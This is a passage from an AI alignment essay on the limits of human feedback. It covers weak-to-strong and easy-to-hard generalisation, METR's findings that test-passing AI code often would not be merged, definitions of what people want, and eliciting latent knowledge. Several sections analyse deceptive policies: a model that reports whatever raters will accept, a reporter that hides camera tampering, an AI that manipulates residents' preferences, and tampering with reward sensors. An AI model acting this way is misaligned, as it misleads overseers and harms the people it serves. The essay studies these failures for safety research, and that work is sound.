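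Later research found further limits. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), an old image-recognition network supervised a much stronger one. The stronger network recovered a large share of the performance gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student could become, and steadily less as the supervisor got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors and traced the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well and express suitable levels of confidence, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. A student that generalises across a narrow gap may well fail to do so across a wider one, though neither result rules it out.

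### Easy questions and hard ones

Easy questions cost less to label than hard ones, and people make fewer mistakes labelling them. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether easy questions are enough to teach a model to answer hard ones. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and maths, trivia, and maths word problems. Their main model, Meta's Llama-2-70b, either saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt or trained on 160, and then answered only hard questions.

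Their measure compares easy examples with hard ones, starting from a model that has seen no examples at all:

$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the accuracy gained from hard examples. This held for several measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. But these percentages can make small effects look large. If hard examples raise accuracy from 50% to 54% and easy ones raise it to 53%, the easy ones have recovered 75% of the gain by adding three percentage points.

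Easy examples can even be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. On the high-school and college questions, easy examples also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, while third-grade examples still recovered 57%. Like OpenAI's researchers, Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge that the model already has. They could not rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test questions, in which case the model may have reproduced memorised answers instead of generalising.

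In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators as well as models that produce answers. They used competition maths problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and gave solutions and correct answers only for levels 1 to 3. They trained an evaluator to judge each step of a solution and used it to score attempts at problems of every level. If an evaluator generalises further than the model it grades, it can guide that model on problems that come without solutions.

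Some of the results support this. One method is to generate many solutions to a problem, add up an evaluator's scores for those that reach the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems. A similar method worked for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt each, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts. This fits Christiano's proposal to train a separate predictor of slow evaluations.

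Reinforcement learning against the evaluator gave a less impressive result on hard problems. These are the accuracies of a 7-billion-parameter model on a 500-problem test:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Adding reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
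| Adding reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

Overall accuracy rose by nearly ten points, but almost all of the gain came from easy problems. Accuracy on the hard ones rose by 2.7 points, or about seven more problems solved out of roughly 260. With better training solutions, the same approach reached 34.0% overall, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all levels. Even then, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on hard problems by about one point.

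Both studies test generalisation from easier problems to harder ones, but "correct" means the same thing for a level 5 problem as for a level 2 problem. Hase and colleagues noted that they could test only questions that people had reliably answered, and that their findings might not extend to unsolved scientific questions. Even generalising to those questions would be a smaller leap than generalising to a goal that people can't define, because an unsolved question in physics has a correct answer that someone might eventually find.

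### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software developers already use both quick feedback and feedback that takes more work. Automatic tests run a program and check its output in seconds. In shared projects, a maintainer usually also reads each change and decides whether to accept, or merge, it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the tests' results with maintainers' decisions.

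METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model could not see the tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four that had passed, about a third of the time the task had taken the maintainers.

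That study was only suggestive, because it had so few submissions and its reviewers knew an AI had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was larger and more careful. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told which changes came from people and which from AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests.

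The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

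METR also expressed the gap as a difference in "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. (This is different from the horizon of feedback.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These estimates are unstable because most tasks were of similar length, but METR considered the large difference between them robust.

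The study may slightly overstate the gap, because it counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that requires a function with a particular name. A valid solution doesn't need that name, so many correct solutions fail such a test. In a small check by METR, the tests had rejected valid changes on one of 27 problems, and correcting for that rate made little difference.

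The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally get comments and revise their work. METR thought that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and did not claim that the models lacked the ability to satisfy maintainers. If telling a model to follow the project's style is enough to fix its change, the model had the skill but didn't use it without being asked. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

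Part of this gap is a difference of degree. Maintainers reject some changes because the code doesn't solve the problem or breaks something else, and more thorough tests could catch those failures. They reject others because the code is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, which the tests weren't designed to measure. This part of the gap is closer to a difference of kind, because passing more tests of the same sort would not make the code easier to read.

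Maintainers can still see these faults, so their review remains evaluation feedback. It is uncertain how closely that review reflects what people want from software. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. METR also considered whether documentation and formatting will matter less once AI systems do most of the work, but thought this somewhat unlikely.

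In these comparisons, people could judge the students' labels, the exam answers and the code soon after a model produced them, so the results don't directly test Christiano's step from a month to two years. A closer test would track merged code changes for two years and record how much maintainers had to rewrite.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Many developers now train models on tasks that a program can check, as DeepSeek did with maths and code. METR suggested that this might make models better at work that programs can check than at other work. If the training does carry over to other work, a model that gets better at passing tests should also write clearer code and better documentation.

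The 2025 comparison contains a small piece of evidence. Reviewers listed the problems in each of the 15 submissions they read:

| Problem found by reviewers | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the model | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
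| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests were more likely to contain working code, as they should be, but otherwise differed little from those that failed. Only four submissions passed, so a different result for one of them would change a percentage for that group by 25 points. All 15 submissions came from the same model, so the table shows how its successes and failures differ but can't show how training on tests affected it.

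Comparing different models addresses that question a little more directly. GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when judged by the automatic tests (39 minutes against 35), but a shorter one when judged by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Two models can therefore do about equally well on what automatic tests can check and differ on the rest, though the time-horizon figures are too noisy to be strong evidence on their own.

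Code quality has also improved. METR found that quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all five models, maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, as one would expect if training on checkable tasks generalised only partly. But this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrank to about 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

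Even a clear trend would leave the cause uncertain, because developers change many things between models, including how much they train on human preferences. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of a model and train just one of them, using only automatic tests. Maintainers who didn't know which copy had written which code would then judge it on qualities the tests don't measure. If the trained copy did better on those qualities, the training would have carried over to them.

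Developers may not wait for that kind of transfer. METR pointed out that an AI judge could score readability and documentation during training, and that if such judges work well, the gap between tests and review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The model would then be trained directly on the AI judge's scores, so the developer would still need maintainers to read some of its code to find out whether it had learned to write code that people can use or only code that the judge rates highly.

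## What people want as a goal without a clean definition

The third step of Christiano's argument depends on the claim that people can't define the underlying goal cleanly. He made this claim in the comments on Ngo's 2021 post, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, but did not say why they can't. Any of three difficulties could be the reason, and only some of them support his argument.

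### Three meanings of "undefined"

A goal may have no short description. Nobody can state in a paragraph what makes code readable, but the maintainers in METR's study could judge the readability of individual changes.

A goal may be clear but impossible to check in time, for example a good rating from residents after 100 years.

Or there may be no fact about what a person really wants. A resident may want cameras on every street and also hate being watched, and there may be nothing else about her that settles which wish should take priority. In that case, research could not discover whether she really wants the cameras.

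Christiano's argument depends on the goal being impossible to check in time. If a goal only lacks a short description, developers can collect people's judgments of examples and train on those. If there is no correct answer about what people want, a model can't get it wrong. But if there is a correct answer and nobody can check it in time, developers can't tell which training methods produced a model that pursues the goal.

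A good definition can sometimes replace a direct check. An engineer can't wait 200 years to see whether a bridge will last, but "stays up" has a precise meaning, and physics connects it to loads and materials that she can measure today. So the argument also depends on the goal being too poorly defined for this kind of calculation. If someone produced a definition that developers could apply to a system's plans today, the third step of the argument would fail.

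### What people choose now

The easiest definition to apply is that people want whatever they currently ask for or choose. This definition would also make the goal the same kind of thing as the feedback.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example of how what a person asks for can differ from what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. If the helper gives him box A, Fred gets what he asked for but not the diamond. In an ordinary sense, Fred wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

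People's present choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want, and their beliefs may be wrong. A resident might vote for more patrols because she thinks burglaries are rising. If she got that idea from notices the AI crime system wrote, the system helped create the preference it then satisfies. If we define what people want by their present choices, we can't count this as a failure.

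A person's present wishes can also contradict each other. Yudkowsky describes someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. He calls this muddle. No helper can fix it by supplying a missing fact.

### What people would endorse after reflection

The usual way to make the goal more precise is to ask what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and got rid of biases they would reject. Christiano relied on this idea in the 2021 thread, where he used "humans' idealized reasoning" to judge whether a generalisation was better.

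This definition creates a problem for him because the underlying goal might differ from evaluation feedback only in degree. Reflection looks like evaluation with more time and information, so the underlying goal might be the result of an inquiry with an unlimited budget.

The answer depends on where the extra information comes from. If the crime system controls the records, people who investigate for longer will read more of its records and become more confident in a false conclusion. Their findings will converge, but not on what the residents would think if nobody had misled them. Christiano can therefore say that the difference in kind is between judges the system can influence and judges it can't.

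The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has long been sympathetic to defining values by reflection, points to a different problem, which is that there are many ways to idealise a person and they may give different answers. If a robot stored its goal in one identifiable place, an engineer could give it more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal. But people's values are tangled up with their habits, beliefs and moods, so a procedure that improves a person's thinking may also change what they value, and nobody has an independent copy of the original values to compare with the result.

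Two idealised versions of the resident who is torn about cameras could learn the same things in a different order and reach different conclusions. One might spend a year with victims of violent crime, then study how governments have misused surveillance, and conclude that the added safety easily justifies the cameras. The other might do the same things in the opposite order and conclude that a watched city isn't worth living in. Neither would have made a factual error, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

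She could choose between the procedures herself, but she would be relying on the present judgement that reflection was supposed to improve. Leaving the choice to her idealised self would require her to decide first which idealised self to ask. A more modest approach is to idealise in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. This works well for obvious improvements, such as getting some sleep or reading the crime figures, but less well after that. Even an early step may strengthen one of her conflicting wishes at the expense of the other.

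This objection shows that some questions about what people want may have no correct answer, but it doesn't show this about every question. Both versions of the resident would be furious to learn that the system had hidden crimes from her. She would reach that verdict after almost any procedure that deserves to be called reflection, and hiding crimes is the kind of failure that worries Christiano. Disagreement between idealisations therefore matters less for his argument than the fact that nobody can consult any of them.

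### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Ruby, pedrochaves and colleagues, in a wiki entry with the same title, summarise the aim as an AI that does what people want it to do, not what they tell it to do.

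Each condition corrects a particular fault. If Fred knew more, he would know which box to ask for. If he thought faster, he would find an easier way to get what he is after. The condition that he be more the person he wishes he were covers a harder case, in which Fred decides to murder Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. People also have to mature together, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

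Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the strong, clear wishes of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them.

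The proposal also allows for failure. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's volition is, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle get too high, the AI must leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

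That is a sensible response when there is no fact of the matter, but the proposal doesn't give developers a way to check anything. Yudkowsky describes the central step, which turns a reading of Fred's brain into Fred's volition, as "something complicated". He thought writing it as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless, so people would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it. Developers would then have to find out whether the AI had learned to extrapolate volition or to produce extrapolations its teachers liked. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a joke about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves, since anyone can call that extrapolating volition.

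The further an extrapolation goes from what a person wants now, the harder it is to check. People can confirm a short extrapolation by explaining it to the person and seeing whether they agree. This doesn't work when the person couldn't understand the extrapolation at all, and a superintelligent system's plans are likely to depend on some extrapolations of that kind.

### How the same behaviour fits opposite wants

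An AI might infer what people want from what they do, without a definition. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even an AI that observed all of people's behaviour couldn't determine what they want without further assumptions.

They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, $R$, gives each possible action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner, $p$, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The behaviour itself is a policy, $\pi$, which is a complete list of what the person does in every situation. The AI knows $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a planner and a reward function for which

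$$p(R) = \pi$$

It can always find too many. For any planner $p$, there is a negative planner that treats every reward function as if it were the opposite one, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If this negative planner receives the opposite reward function, the two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who wants $R$ and pursues it with ordinary competence therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of $R$ and is equally incompetent at pursuing it.

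Take an invented example. Ben carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. On Mondays, he leaves it at home whatever the weather. At least five explanations fit everything he does:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| To carry an umbrella only when it rains | Well, but he forgets it on Mondays | Reminding him on wet Mondays |
| To carry an umbrella only when it's dry | As badly as possible, and he forgets it on Mondays | Taking the umbrella away when it rains |
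| To do exactly what he does, Mondays included | Perfectly | Leaving him alone |
| To avoid everything he does | As badly as possible | Stopping whatever he is about to do |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores his wants | Nothing, since he has no wants |

Watching Ben for another year wouldn't help, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour. Asking him might not help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a man who pursues his goals as badly as possible might describe them just as badly.

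An AI that prefers the simplest explanation won't necessarily choose the sensible one over the four silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. But the last three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than the policy. "He wants to do exactly what he does" adds only a few instructions, so it is always close to the shortest explanation possible. The reversed explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two have nearly the same length, and the sensible one is not guaranteed to be shorter.

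The sensible explanation of a real person probably needs much more information, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose that a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to write down, the fixed-habit explanation takes 1,000,100 and the sensible one takes 1,050,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the fixed-habit explanation is $2^{49{,}900}$ times more probable than the sensible one.

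Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the shortest possible, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer. The proof makes the mild assumption that the programming language is reasonable, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol. The conjecture is supported by informal arguments, and for Ben, whose only quirk is forgetting his umbrella on Mondays, the sensible explanation is very short. But even if the conjecture is false, the AI can't tell the sensible explanation from its reverse.

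Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that the potential loss is large. Whatever an AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, where regret is how far the AI falls short of the best it could have achieved. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with some planner.

### What people add to the evidence

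People often agree on how to explain each other's behaviour. Anyone who knew Ben would say that he forgets his umbrella on Mondays. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would allow an AI to infer the rest.

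Knowing how a person reasons can also help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win and have estimated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same choice through different calculations, so someone who could read her thoughts as a program could tell which goal she had. The observer would still have to know what the parts of the program represent, since a variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else.

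A modern language model has a lot of evidence that the AI in the proof lacks. Its training text includes many remarks about what people want and where they went wrong. It could learn to predict that Ben's friends would call him forgetful even if it didn't share their assumptions, because their opinions are observable. Developers would then only have to get the model to act on the judgements it can already predict, rather than write down the normative assumptions themselves.

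But those judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. The model would have to decide whose judgement to use and when. This hardly matters for most ordinary mistakes, because almost everyone agrees about them.

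Even an AI that is nearly certain what a person wants may have a reason to interfere with it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that thinks there is a small chance that people's real wants include whatever someone has manipulated them into wanting. Suppose that this chance is 1%, and that a resident left alone would get 10 points of what she wants now. If the AI gave her an easily satisfied craving, she would get 9.95 points by her original standard and 100 points by the new one. The AI's expected score for manipulating her would be

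$$0.99 \times 9.95 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 10.85$$

This beats the 10 points for leaving her alone. A definition of what people want must therefore cover which influences on their wants are acceptable. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework does not yet include ideas such as self-determination.

The result supports Christiano on one point, which is that behaviour alone, including giving ratings, can't be used to check what people want. But it doesn't show that there is no fact about what they want, and Ben presumably does want to stay dry.

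### Learning a concept without a definition

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the things people call games seem to have no single feature in common. Chess has a winner, for example, but there is none when a child bounces a ball against a wall. Children still learn the word from examples and corrections, and a model might learn what people want in the same way.

Modern models seem to have learned much of what people want without being given a clean definition. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an interview with the philosopher, Patel observed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, understands human values and can explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad. If so, the lack of a short description is not much of an obstacle.

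In the 2021 thread, Ngo argued that people placed in a new field, with only spoken instructions and feedback, quickly learn sophisticated concepts and pursue those instead of whatever is easiest to measure. Christiano replied that his argument was about people's motivations, not their ability to learn such concepts. A con artist, for example, understands honesty very well. A model that can explain what residents want has the knowledge it would need to serve them, but the same knowledge would also help it please them without serving them.

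Concepts learned from examples also become less reliable far from those examples. Suppose one person thinks of health as having organs in good condition, and another thinks of it as being able to do what healthy people do. They will agree about nearly every hospital patient today, but they may disagree completely about someone who has replaced most of their organs with better machines. Nobody has to choose between the two concepts until technology makes such a person possible, and a powerful AI could create many new situations like this.

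A developer could have the model list several reasonable ways to extend the examples it has seen, find a situation in which they conflict, and ask people what they think. This should work well when people can understand the situation and have a settled opinion about it. It works less well for choices about the distant future, where people may answer confidently without having thought much, or answer differently if the questions come in another order.

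### Concepts that many learners may find

Some concepts may be easy to learn because of how the world is structured. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to know whether the room is comfortable needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and humidity. Almost any intelligent system that had to predict how air affects other things would benefit from tracking temperature. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

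If what people want is a concept of this kind, the argument is less worrying. Training feedback would only have to point to a concept the model had already formed, rather than define the goal, and rough feedback might be enough for that. A few hundred imperfect examples can pick out "dog" for a learner that already distinguishes dogs from other things.

The hypothesis is more plausible for knowledge than for goals. A model that has to predict the world gains accuracy by adopting concepts that fit the world. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever predicts or produces a high score. If raters sometimes prefer a pleasant falsehood, the concept that best fits the score is the raters' approval, even if the model also has an accurate concept of what would help them. The model's goal will probably use concepts it already has, which helps, but not necessarily the one developers intended.

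What raters will approve of also looks like a natural concept, because knowing what people like helps any system that has to predict human behaviour. So even if the hypothesis is true, it may not favour what people want over what they would rate highly. It does make strange, arbitrary goals less likely, which leaves these two as the main candidates.

### Narrower goals

Developers may not need a model that knows what is good for humanity. They could aim for one that tells the truth as it sees it, or that follows instructions as the person meant them. Yudkowsky warned that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree with. He later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition is too difficult a target for anyone's first superintelligent system.

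Honesty is a good candidate because it has a fairly short definition. A model is honest if what it tells people matches what it believes. The word "believes" is vague when applied to a network, but this definition doesn't require a theory of human flourishing or a choice between idealisations. If the crime system is honest and believes burglaries have risen, it will report the rise. The inquiry could then ask it whether any of its policies had made crimes harder to report. Residents would still have to decide whether to accept cameras, but honesty would remove much of the difference between how safe the city looks and how safe it is.

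"Follow instructions as meant" covers more of what people use AI for, but it is less clear. Part of what it requires is knowing what the person had in mind, which a model can ask about. In 2021, Ngo gave the example of a model that talks to the person to clarify the concepts in an instruction before carrying it out. But people often have nothing in mind about the side effects that matter most. A mayor who orders a reduction in burglaries by spring may never have thought about the effect on youth clubs. What she meant then becomes what she would have said if someone had mentioned them. This is a small idealisation, and she could confirm it in a minute, unlike a claim about what she would say after studying for a thousand years.

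An AI that follows instructions also gives less protection against bad ones. Yudkowsky imagined a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous and then grants it when Fred insists. He didn't think giving Fred this genie would count as helping him.

There is also a good case for Christiano's view that what the person giving an instruction would rate highly is better specified than the spirit of the instruction. An experimenter can show that person the result and record their rating, but no similar procedure reveals the spirit of an instruction, especially when its author never considered the case at hand.

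The rating is also ambiguous, in some ways that Christiano pointed out. A model that aims for high ratings might be aiming for what enters the training algorithm, what someone records in the dataset or what reaches the sensors. These are the same during ordinary training but can differ if the model can tamper with any of them. A model might also discover after release that nobody is rating it any more, and Christiano thought some models would then no longer have a clear idea of what they were aiming for. A rating also depends on who gives it and how much they know at the time. Defining it as the rating someone would give if they knew everything relevant brings back the problem of defining idealised preferences.

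How easily a network learns a goal may not depend on how well people can specify it. People find "dog" hard to define, but networks learn it readily. Christiano's comparison is a good reply to anyone who expects a network to learn obedience because it is the clearer target, but it doesn't show that the network will learn to pursue high ratings instead.

Narrower goals help most with the two difficulties that his argument doesn't depend on. Honesty, for example, has a short description, and there is usually a fact about whether a statement matches a belief. But honesty is still hard to check. When the crime system reports that its policies haven't discouraged anyone from reporting a burglary, raters can see whether the report is clear and plausible, but not what the system believes.

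## Why the same feedback fits both a truthful policy and a pleasing one

Suppose the crime system believes that burglaries have risen. It could report the rise, or it could report a fall that a rater can't disprove, and she might score both reports equally well. Her feedback then fits a policy of reporting whatever she will accept just as well as it fits a policy of reporting what the system believes. Which policy a model learns depends on the raters' mistakes and on what kind of policy the training method tends to find.

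### Facts that a model uses but doesn't report

Christiano's 2020 essay illustrates inaccessible information with a model that can predict what a person will say next but can't describe what that person is thinking. He says a fact can become accessible through direct checking or through transfer.

Direct checking means testing a claim against facts people already have. For simplicity, Christiano counts a claim as checkable if someone could test it even once during training. This includes claims about how Alice would answer a particular question, since someone can ask her, but not claims about what she would do in conditions that nobody can create.

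Transfer occurs when the simplest model that reports the checkable facts also reports another fact. For example, if the simplest way to predict the next day is an accurate physical simulation, developers could run the same simulation forward a year and get predictions they had never trained for. Christiano calls this kind of transfer "dicey".

The two routes can build on each other, since a fact that people gain by transfer may help them check another. Information is accessible if people can reach it by using the two routes repeatedly, and inaccessible otherwise. In Christiano's examples, people can check what a financial statement shows, but perhaps not how much money they really have, and they can find out whether an argument is convincing more easily than whether it is correct.

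Training a model to predict Alice's words is unlikely to transfer to describing her thoughts. The model may have learned almost everything it needs to understand her, but it still needs machinery to turn its internal picture into a description that people can follow. Predicting her words doesn't require that machinery, so the simplest model that predicts them will probably lack it.

### Three models with the same knowledge

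Christiano compares three models that share one body of knowledge and differ in what they do with it. He calls them $M$, $M^*$ and BAD. Here is how each might answer an invented question from the city's investigators, who want to know how many burglaries went unreported last month:

| Model | How it answers | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Reports accessible facts only | Nothing meaningful |
| $M^*$ | Also puts its beliefs about inaccessible facts into words | 400, its own best estimate |
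| BAD | Works out which answer will get the best score | 150, the figure the investigators would find most believable |

$M^*$ has to be more complex than $M$. If the simplest model that reports the checkable facts also revealed the unreported burglaries, those burglaries would be accessible by definition. Developers who want $M^*$ therefore need training that penalises $M$. Penalising $M$ is easy because it can't give coherent answers about burglaries that nobody reported. Developers can require correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers everywhere else.

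BAD also meets those requirements. It gives the true answer where people can check, because that answer scores best there, and elsewhere it gives whatever will look right. BAD is the instrumental policy, and $M^*$ is the intended one.

BAD may also be the simpler addition to $M$. Scores are accessible information because developers compute them. $M$ can therefore already predict which answer will score well, and BAD only needs a rule that replaces the question "How many burglaries went unreported?" with "Which answer to that question will score best?" $M^*$, by contrast, needs new machinery to translate its beliefs into words.

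The rule works badly in a weak model, which can't predict its raters well enough. Christiano expects BAD to score at least as well as $M^*$ by the time models reach roughly human level. He calls the argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that a solution could exploit one of its gaps.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this comparison into a specific problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond.

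To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must in some sense register that someone has tampered with the camera. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

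Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator turns the predictor's internal quantities into human concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that answer.

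The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training cases. Their answers differ when a stronger AI finds a plan that people can't follow and that involves tampering no viewer could detect. The direct translator's answer is then that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is safe.

The direct translator corresponds to $M^*$, and the human simulator closely resembles BAD. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe, while BAD predicts what would score best. These predictions are the same when the score measures agreement with people's answers.

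This problem would remain even if people could define everything they wanted, because it arises even for a question as clear as whether a diamond is in a room.

### What wrong labels cost a truthful model

The explanation so far applies when raters make no mistakes in training. If they make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the human simulator scores better than the truthful policy because it reproduces them.

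Suppose developers collect 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 200, or 2%, are wrong. The mistakes follow a pattern. For instance, raters might always accept a claim that extra patrols reduced crime in a district where burglaries were already falling before the patrols began.

A standard way to score predictions is to charge a model $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it gave probability $p$ to the label that turned up. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The truthful policy works out the correct answer and allows for a 2% chance that the rater got it wrong. It pays about 0.029 bits for each of the 9,800 correct labels, or 285.6 bits in all. For each of the 200 wrong labels it pays about 5.64 bits, or 1,128.8 in all. The total is about 1,414 bits, which is 10,000 times the entropy of a 2% error:

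$$-0.02\log_2 0.02 - 0.98\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.1414 \text{ bits per label}$$

A policy that predicts the labels exactly, mistakes included, pays nothing.

Suppose the learner also penalises complexity, picking the policy with the smallest sum of prediction loss and description length (the number of bits needed to write the policy down). It will then pick the truthful policy only if that policy's description is more than 1,414 bits shorter than the pleasing policy's. That is about 177 characters of text at eight bits each.

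The cost falls quickly as the labels improve:

| Predictable mistakes in 10,000 labels | Extra cost of the truthful policy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,414 bits |
| 10 | 114 bits |
| 1 | 15 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits |

Collecting more labels of the same quality increases the truthful policy's disadvantage. With a million labels and the same 2% error rate, it needs about 141,400 extra bits to encode the label errors, while the descriptions of the two policies stay the same length.

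Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If all 200 were random, neither policy could predict them, and both would need 1,414 bits to encode them. If half were random, the pleasing policy would need about 808 bits, about 606 fewer than the truthful one. Careless raters therefore do less damage than raters who share a bias.

Real networks don't measure their own description length, so these figures illustrate the problem but can't predict what a particular network will learn. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar standard without this calculation. They write that if the honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, training can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000, which means most such datasets would contain no mistakes.

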